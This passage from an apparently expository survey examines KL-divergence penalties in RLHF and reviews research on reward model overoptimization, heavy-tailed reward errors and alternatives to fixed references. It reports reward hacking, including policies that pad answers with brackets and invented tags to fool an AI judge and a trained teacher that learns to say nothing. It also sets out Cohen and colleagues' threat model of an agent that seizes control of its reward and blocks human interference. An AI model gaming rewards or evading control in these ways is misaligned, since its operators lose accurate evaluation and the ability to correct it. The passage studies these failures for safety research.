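A better reward model moves the peak to a higher KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, A stayed about the same for proxies of every size, while B fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If A is 1, lowering B from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the true reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. More labels also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)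 addresses that question by treating the KL divergence and the amount of preference data as two separate budgets.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller policy and gained less, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Methods that build the reference into the loss also show the hump. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits DPO and similar methods too, when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the true reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

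### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies with no KL penalty. In one set of runs they varied β, and found that the true reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A larger β made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but the unpenalized policy had the same true reward when it passed that divergence earlier in training. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping the run early.

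In these runs, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, which widened the gap between them. The higher proxy reward is expected mathematically, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence from the reference.

Early stopping can still be valuable. With A = 1 and B = 0.4, a policy that settles at 5 nats, a quarter of the distance to the peak, has a true reward of 1.52, compared with 1.79 at the peak and 1.11 at 80 nats. Stopping much too soon loses less reward than stopping too late by the same factor, which favors a cautious β when nobody can measure the true reward. But the penalty doesn't show where the peak is, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality to choose either β or a stopping point well.

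Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why. The gold model also stands in for human labelers, and its labels are correct by definition, so the experiment can't capture errors that human labelers make, such as the preference for copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summaries.

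### Errors that a small divergence does not contain

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change could alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence.

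In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze how severe the second possibility can be. They model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and consider how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, for instance as 1/t³. They prove that if the proxy reward of the reference's outputs is heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy exceeds that level in average proxy reward while staying below that divergence from the reference.

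To construct such a policy, the proof raises the total probability of outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t and slightly scales down the probabilities of all other outputs to compensate. This adds at least about c to the average reward, whatever the threshold, because the favored outputs all score above t. The table uses c = 10 and compares the divergence when the reference policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and with probability e^(−t), which is not.

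| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The divergence is roughly the new probability of an extreme output times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose. Under the heavy tail, as the threshold rises, the new probability shrinks quickly while the logarithm grows slowly, so their product goes to zero. Under the exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which offsets the shrinking probability and keeps the product roughly constant. If rewards followed a normal distribution, the change in the top row would already need about 500 nats.

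The policy in the bottom row behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time. If the extreme scores are errors, its true reward is practically unchanged, while its average proxy reward is at least 10 units higher. A larger β does not prevent this, because raising the threshold reduces the divergence further. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

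Kwa and colleagues prove a much more encouraging result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The penalty then works as intended, because relaxing it eventually leads to real improvement.

The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training would find them. An output that the reference policy produces once in 10^18 attempts will not turn up during training by chance. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training, and that reward and divergence may well both grow, with some true improvement along the way. They are more worried about a fixed KL target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues' controller maintained in 2019. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary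 answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how extreme the exploited error is. If the divergence is held constant, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers or exploiting errors less often. Once the exploits provide most of the reward, lowering quality loses less reward than exploiting less often.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal in most of these tests, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

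Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so they also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, while the chat model's text averaged 0.33. The chat model gave that sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raise average reward by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's outputs. The catastrophic policy was therefore not a practical threat for this reward model, at least with the sequences that the search found.

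Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though light-tailed errors should have been safe. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality. Suppose a reward model makes errors only on outputs of middling quality, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores can then go mostly to middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores stops improving quality. Gao and colleagues give a compatible explanation, attributing the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They show that with independent, normally distributed error, true reward would still rise with the proxy, but more slowly, by half as much if quality and error have equal variance. In either account, the KL penalty limits the damage without addressing its source, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty cannot fully explain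 RLHF's success.

### Steering training towards accurate rewards

If a reward model is accurate in some regions and inaccurate in others, steering the policy towards the accurate ones might work better than keeping it near its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a way to do this without a reference policy. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward. An odd piece of formatting, for example, may raise an answer's score a great deal without making the answer better. If true quality changes gradually between similar outputs, a large difference in their scores must be partly error.

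The gradient of the average reward points in the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the objective, which favors policies where small parameter changes have little effect on the average reward. The program computes the correction by taking the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, taking the gradient again on the same outputs, and comparing the two. On one mathematics task, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

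The supporting proof assumes a policy with continuous actions and normally distributed noise, and language models do not meet that assumption. It also does not cover proxies that are wrong over a broad, flat region, where the method could encourage reward hacking. The case for the method is therefore mostly empirical.

Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty and with no regularization on Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. For chat, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged the policy's answers against reference answers. For mathematics, they used GSM8K's grade-school word problems with two kinds of reward, one from a rule that checked the final answer and one from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and rated the response for correctness from 1 to 5. The figures are win rates for chat and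 true accuracy for mathematics.

| Task and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
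| Mathematics with a rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics with an AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with an AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a reward model or an AI judge supplied the reward, the KL penalty always beat no regularization. The chat results count against the idea that the penalty is only a form of early stopping. The team stopped every chat run early based on its win rate in training, yet the unpenalized 3-billion-parameter model still finished more than eight points behind the penalized one. Gao and colleagues' caution about training settings therefore seems justified.

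The most dramatic failure occurred with the AI judge. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% correct answers to almost none. In the smaller model's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy hacked the judge by filling its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this, presumably because such strings are very unlikely under the reference policy.

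When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty did not help, and the smallest model scored about eight points lower with it. This is consistent with the practice of training reasoning models without a KL penalty. The penalty probably lowered the score by slowing learning. A correct answer earned a reward of up to two, and by the optimal-policy formula, a reward difference of two at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^40, so the optimum should not have been the limiting factor.

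Even with the rule-based reward, the unregularized policy concentrated on formatting, which earned up to three points, rather than correctness, which earned up to two. Gradient regularization reduced this problem. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy was 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% with no regularization, the only alternative the team tested there. On the hardest fifth of the problems, the unregularized model's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps and then slipped to 14.3%, while the regularized model reached 16.2%.

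Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row of the table, but the margins should be read with some caution. For mathematics, the team did not tune β and used a conservative value from the chat experiments. They also put the KL estimate into the loss, which does not give exactly the update that the objective requires. For chat, they tuned the strength of each method, and the margins there were smaller for the two smaller models. GPT-4.1-Nano both produced the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates measure agreement with that model, not with people.

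The advantage also depended on the reward model. The team repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter chat experiment twice, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. But with the most accurate of the three reward models, gradient regularization lost by 2.2 points to a method that keeps the KL penalty and changes the reference policy.

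### Resetting the reference

That method is the reference reset. The policy trains with an ordinary KL penalty for a while, here 200 steps, and then a copy of it replaces the reference. Ackermann and colleagues took the technique from ProRL, a 2025 project on reasoning models, whose developers had introduced resets because the KL term eventually overwhelmed the reward.

On paper, resetting is the same as using a smaller β. If each round of training reaches its optimum, every round multiplies an output's probability by exp( r(y)/β ) and rescales. After k rounds with the same reward and the same β, the policy is proportional to

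π_ref(y) exp( k r(y)/β ),

which is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier example of three answers, the optimum at β = 1 was 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Making that the reference and repeating the round gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, the same as a single round at β = 0.5.

In practice the two procedures gave different results. The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts and, following Gao and colleagues, used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not benefit (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

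For the smaller Pythia model, the team then compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. By the formula, these should be equivalent after five rounds. The proxy rewards were indeed similar at about that point, but the true reward was considerably higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets. The team also tried keeping the original reference and dividing β by 2, then 3, and so on, each time a reset would have happened. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

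The formula does not describe how true reward changes during training, and the explanation from Ackermann and colleagues depends on those changes. In each round, the proxy reward rises quickly and levels off, but the gradient keeps shrinking. As it shrinks, the proxy becomes more accurate on the policy's own outputs. A reset then anchors the next round to this region, whereas lowering β only loosens the tie to the original model. Longer rounds gave better results, which supports this explanation, but they also required more computation.

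In the chat experiments, resetting the reference worked slightly better than keeping it fixed for the smallest model, slightly worse for the middle one and 3.6 points worse for the largest. Resets made little difference when applied to DPO on the summarization task. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks that training could exploit.

After several resets of the reference, no term in the objective measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. Unwanted behavior learned in one round can therefore carry over into the next reference, which is why OpenAI's book-summarization team went back to a supervised reference. An earlier method, Elastic Reset (2023), avoids this by resetting the policy instead of the reference. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a running average of the policy's parameters, periodically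 replaces the policy with that average, and restarts the average from the original model.

### References that follow the policy

A reference can also move continuously. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, note that PPO restrains a policy twice, with a penalty for leaving the original model and a limit on departing from the current one. As the policy moves away from the original, fewer and fewer policies are close to both. They replace the two restraints with a single penalty toward a blend, in which each output's probability is proportional to

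π_ref(y)^w × π_now(y)^(1−w),

where π_now is the policy at the latest update and w is the weight on the original model.

With exact updates and a fixed reward, repeating this process leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/(wβ) ). The blend therefore leads to the same policy as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of wβ. That coefficient is 0.005 at β = 0.05 and w = 0.1, the values He and colleagues used in some of their tests. If w is zero, the penalty no longer pulls the policy toward the original model, and the policy can keep narrowing until it produces only the top-scoring output.

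A language model judge preferred PPO with the blend to ordinary PPO in 58.5% of comparisons, or 60.4% when the usual limit on updates was also kept. The full method, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on weighted samples, won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model across three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO came from summarization (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were almost equal on harmlessness. Even a weak tie to the original model helped. When the researchers set w to zero, the policy began to hack the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its answers never ended.

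Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, depart further from a fixed standard. They prompt the reference model to correct any errors in the policy's answer and repeat everything else word for word. The policy then trains to imitate the corrected version. If the answer was already good, the correction changes nothing and the constraint is weak. The constraint therefore depends on how the reference model corrects the answer, and no longer on the probability it would have given that answer on its own.

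Ma and colleagues compared the refiner with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming. With the fixed penalty, the KL divergence and the reward both levelled off early. The unconstrained policy improved for a time and then collapsed. With the refiner, both reward and divergence continued to rise. The team had raised the learning rate until the run with a fixed penalty began to collapse, and then tuned the penalty's coefficient, so they chose conditions in which a fixed reference was likely to perform poorly.

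The dialogue comparison used the reward model's score, a proxy for answer quality, as its reward. This score and the KL divergence also rise together during overoptimization, so the dialogue result shows that training was stable but not that the answers got better. The evidence from programming is stronger, because the team tested a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on new problems. It solved an average of 25.2% of them before reinforcement learning, 29.3% after training with DAPO, a recent variant of GRPO, and 33.0% with the refiner added. The refiner increased training time from 17.8 to 26.3 hours.

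The refiner is weak against reward hacking. Its corrections are sometimes worse than the original, so the team keeps only those that the reward scores higher. This works well when the reward comes from running tests on a program. But with a flawed reward model, a correction that removed an exploit would lower the score and be discarded.

### Limiting the search or repairing the reward

A moving reference gives the policy more freedom than a fixed one, but in both cases the KL penalty only narrows the policy's search and does not correct the faulty reward scores. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object to the whole approach on these grounds in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that keeping the policy near a reference can be useful, but that it suppresses valuable improvements and obscures the deeper question of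 what the policy should be optimizing.

The proposed alternative changes the reward signal to allow for possible errors. It assumes that the learned scores for a prompt may be wrong by up to some total amount, and selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the gap between its reward and that of the best policy under the same corrected scores. Suppose two answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.9. If the scores could be wrong by 0.1 in total, the selected policy always gives the first answer. If they could be wrong by 0.5, it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. The split depends on the scores and the assumed error, not on how often the reference policy would give either answer.

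Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model against one reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Their method, which allows for error in the reward model, reached a peak true reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. None of these runs included a KL penalty, so the experiment shows that allowing for error beats ignoring it, but not whether it beats a KL penalty with a well-chosen β. The method still uses the starting model as a reference, but only to set how much error it assumes, which grows with the policy's KL divergence from that model.

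More direct repairs are possible, but they aren't always effective. Averaging several reward models gave a peak of only 0.94 on the same benchmark. Gao and colleagues consider retraining the reward model k times along the way, each time with fresh labels on the policy's current outputs, which someone must supply. If the constants in their formula stay the same and the distances add up, this raises the final true reward by B d log k. With A = 1 and B = 0.4, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the 1.79 reached at the old peak. They did not test this extrapolation, and it must break down for large k.

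The best defense of the penalty is that it requires no knowledge of where the reward is wrong. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality that makes this precise. For any positive number λ,

average error under π ≤ (1/λ) [ KL(π || π_ref) + log( average of exp(λ × error) under π_ref ) ],

where the error is the absolute difference between proxy and true reward. The second term depends only on how well the reward model performs on the reference's own outputs. If it does well there, a policy with a small KL divergence cannot have a large average error, whichever outputs the errors fall on. The guarantee disappears when the errors are heavy-tailed, because the second term is then infinite for every λ, which is consistent with what Kwa and colleagues proved.

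For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs, replacing the flawed judge helped more than adding a KL penalty. Adding the penalty while keeping the judge raised final accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. Replacing the judge with a rule, without any penalty, raised it to 72.9%. They could use a rule because every GSM8K problem has a known answer, but nobody has a comparable rule for recognizing a good summary.

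## A simulated teacher that learned to say nothing: anchoring to an imitation of people

A KL penalty can make up for a flawed reward only if the reference policy deserves trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to a very good imitator of people and still do what no person would do. On their argument, a pretrained model doesn't deserve that trust just because it imitates human writing, even though few people would do the things that developers fear from a system built to maximize reward.

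### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The demonstration needs only one decision with two outcomes. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and an imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. KL(person || imitator) is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, so by this measure the imitation is excellent. If the trained policy behaves exactly like the imitator, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero. But KL(trained policy || person) is infinite, because the trained policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

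Keeping a policy near the imitator in KL divergence puts no limit on how far it is from the person, even if the imitator is near the person. With ordinary distances there would be a limit, because two towns that are each within a mile of a third can't be more than two miles apart.

The direction of the divergence is part of the problem. Pretraining reduces KL(people || imitator), which hardly increases if the imitator assigns a little probability to something people never do. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. A policy that always took the action in the example would be log 200, or 5.3 nats, from the imitator, well within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment.

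### Why new situations make bad conduct cheap

Cohen and colleagues examine how much probability even an ideal imitator must leave on actions its demonstrators would never choose. Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method considers every computer program that could predict a person's next action and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Bayes's rule then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the data well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

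The paper's main theorem is about the first time an event occurs, such as the next action being likely to send an email to the White House. For every program that predicts people's behavior, a somewhat longer one makes the same predictions until the event occurs and predicts reward-maximizing actions from then on. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so if the longer program has Δ extra bits, it still has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one. Over all programs together, the imitator assigns at least that fraction of its probability to the hypothesis that people will now start maximizing reward.

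The extra length Δ covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number the program uses to determine when its search for a good policy has succeeded, and some fixed code. Δ doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behaved, so choosing more careful demonstrators doesn't reduce the fraction. Simpler conduct does get more probability, because it takes less code to describe.

A trained policy can therefore switch to maximizing reward with a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) across all its later actions, because the imitator's predictions adapt to what the policy has already done. Suppose an imitator of a teacher gives 99.9% of its weight to a program that predicts silence in 1% of turns, and 0.1% to a program that predicts only silence from now on. If the trained policy is always silent, each turn shifts weight toward the program that predicts only silence.

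| Silent turn | Imitator's probability of silence | KL divergence added, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| Second | 10.0% | 2.30 |
| Third | 91.0% | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The total never exceeds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the silence lasts. If the reference were the ordinary teacher alone, each silent turn would add 4.6 nats, and a hundred would add 461.

The policy can wait for a suitable new event before it switches, because behaving like the reference until then uses up none of its allowed KL divergence.

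Cohen and colleagues worry about this because they see near-maximal reward as a sign of danger. For an agent acting in the real world, the only way to keep its reward near the maximum permanently might be to take control of the reward and stop people from interfering. They think a safety penalty should at least prevent that.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which compares probabilities directly instead of averaging log-ratios, could make matters worse. The researchers prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. With a limit of 10%, a policy could, in a tenth of cases, do something the person would never do. Any finite limit on KL divergence from the same perfect reference would forbid such actions.

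### Why more data helps so slowly

The theorem's bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data, so more demonstrations don't by themselves justify relaxing the limit on KL divergence, even though they make the imitator more accurate. More data helps only by covering more of the simple events. Once an event has occurred, the imitator has evidence of how people respond to it, and the next unprecedented event takes a longer description. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event of your last month with that of your second month of life.

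They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof relies on a special kind of event, the arrival of a particular time step. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple new event still ahead. It may be too far ahead for any real agent to reach. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee from more data, but it doesn't show that every agent will meet a simple new event while it is running.

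### The silent teacher

To see whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The student's lines came from the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from Mistral. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy, so the KL divergence measured how much the trained teacher differed from the teacher Mixtral would have written.

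The team first tried a KL penalty with a fixed β but had trouble finding a value that worked. Once the policy learned a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a β large enough to prevent this, the policy never started to learn. They therefore built a hard KL limit into the policy. For each token, the network outputs the share of the remaining KL budget to use, and the program blends the network's proposed probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. The budget was either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. In theory, a budget and a penalty lead to the same kind of optimal policy, with a smaller budget corresponding to a larger β.

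The policy learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. A delighted reply could earn at most 1 and took up far more of the 256 tokens, so many empty replies gave more total reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also changed the transcript from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change or for making every reply empty, but the policy still used almost all of it to move towards silence.

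As the theory predicts, most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. The team trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore apply to cases where optimization succeeds.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher behaved better and which teacher's behavior was more complex or unpredictable. The figures are the share of comparisons that the less heavily optimized teacher won.

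| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Mixtral against the 10-nat policies | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Untuned Mixtral against the 20-nat policies | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| The 10-nat policies against the 20-nat policies | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Training made the teacher worse than the model it started from, even though it stayed within a KL divergence that sounds modest. When a student wrote "I didn't want to bother you", the teacher didn't answer, which Cohen and colleagues say would probably seem condescending.

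They also argue that the trained teacher was further from real people than from Mixtral. If a policy always produces a certain kind of conversation and stays within 10 nats of the reference, the reference must produce that kind at least once in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in reply to such remarks in even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data. If they are right, this behavior was more likely under Mixtral than in the data, and the trained policy exploited the difference.

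The argument is reasonable but not exact. Nobody counted such conversations, and the 10-nat policies were only moderately successful at staying silent. A policy that produced silent conversations half the time could stay within 10 nats even if Mixtral produced them only once in two billion conversations. Mixtral also imitates documents rather than teachers, and some documents are worksheets with blank lines of dialogue for students to fill in, so silence may be more common in the data than in classrooms. That would make Mixtral a better imitator of its data than the argument implies, but still a poor substitute for a trustworthy teacher.

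### The whole conversation or the average token

A developer can report KL divergence as a total for the whole output or as an average per token, and the two can give very different impressions. A total of ten nats over 256 tokens averages 0.039 nats per token. In the 2019 sentiment experiments, the same total covered 24 tokens, so the average was more than ten times higher.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether spreading the same total divergence over a longer conversation, which lowers the average per token, would make the policy look more like the reference. They retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same budgets. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. In a longer conversation, a larger share of the tokens comes after the switch to silence, when staying silent adds almost no divergence. The 20-nat policy at 512 tokens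 had the same average divergence per token as the 10-nat policy at 256, yet it was silent more of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of the total.

A common implementation of the penalty makes a sequence's total divergence harder to control. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that developers often define a separate KL loss for each token and follow its gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that this penalizes each token only for its own divergence, whereas the gradient of the whole-sequence divergence also penalizes it for the divergence of every later token. The difference matters little for silence, because staying silent soon adds little divergence, but it matters more when a harmless-looking token leads to text that increasingly departs from the reference.

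### How far the experiment supports the theory

The experiment confirms much of the argument. A reference that imitates human writing left enough probability on inhuman conduct for training to reinforce it, the conduct was simple, and continuing it incurred little KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the premise that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward. Silence is simple under any reward. It earned a high reward here only because of how the classifier scored empty replies, and scoring them at zero would have removed this particular exploit.

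Another, simpler explanation for why continued silence incurred so little KL penalty is that language models tend strongly to repeat what is already in the text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that when a sentence of random tokens is repeated often enough, its probability rises from almost zero to nearly one. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that models can also fall back on repetition when they are uncertain about the next token. This tendency would lower the penalty for any repetitive behavior, including silence, but would lower it much less for a complicated plan to gain control of a reward. We can't tell from the experiment whether Mixtral's behavior came from this narrow habit or from something closer to the broad open-mindedness in the theory.

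The quantities in the theorem are also likely to be much larger than the budgets in the experiment. The fixed code has to include a search over possible policies and an implementation of Bayes's rule. Cohen and colleagues call this code small, but even if Δ were only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the theorem's upper limit on the KL divergence from the switch would be 693 nats. The actual divergence could be lower, but the theorem guarantees nothing at 10 or 20 nats. It is more relevant to agents that act for a long time under a per-token limit, because at 0.039 nats per token an agent would accumulate 693 nats in about 18,000 tokens.

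It is harder to judge how well the theory applies to real models, because Solomonoff induction is not computable and no language model is an explicit Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to be wary as real systems come to reason more that way. They also cite the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they favor short programs in a similar way. The theory is therefore a plausible warning, but experiments are needed to find how small the KL penalty for a given bad behavior is in a given model.

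In the 2024 theory by Cohen and colleagues, the danger comes from adding an optimizer to an imitator of humans, not from imitation itself. The imitator assigns small probabilities to inhuman conduct and would rarely act on them by itself, but the optimizer searches for such conduct. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), by two of the same researchers, rejects several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

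### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference policy, the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its models, so one unlikely model is enough to keep an action possible. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human demonstrator to decide.

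Suppose three models of a teacher have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict silence with probabilities of 0%, 30% and 100%. Their weighted average is 3.7%, so choosing silence adds a KL divergence of only 3.3 nats. The pessimistic imitator first discards implausible models. It ranks all the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two models and discards the third. It then gives each action the lowest probability that either remaining model assigns, which is 0% for silence and 70% for speaking, and asks for help in the other 30% of cases. A policy with a finite KL divergence from this reference can therefore never choose silence.

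If the model that correctly describes the teacher is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of every action is no higher than the teacher's. The KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the teacher, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the teacher. An ordinary imitator couldn't ensure this. The probability that the correct model is always kept is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%.

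Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value. In their toy simulation, an imitator with about half a million models learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or in about 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. But the theoretical upper bound on the sum is very loose. Making α ten times smaller, which makes the guarantee more reliable, multiplies the bound by 1,000.

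The guarantee also requires at least one of the imitator's models to be correct, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings. A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows a practical way to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for language models, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their remedy. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

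### What caution costs

A reference that rules out whatever people might never do also rules out some good ideas. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible performance. Readers who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how serious the loss would be. One suggested that wherever developers can extrapolate a reward to new situations, they can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, because people can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. This is a good objection to using imitation as the standard for tasks that people cannot do.

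A third comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. It suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. The commenter had not tested whether models would give strange summaries a low probability.

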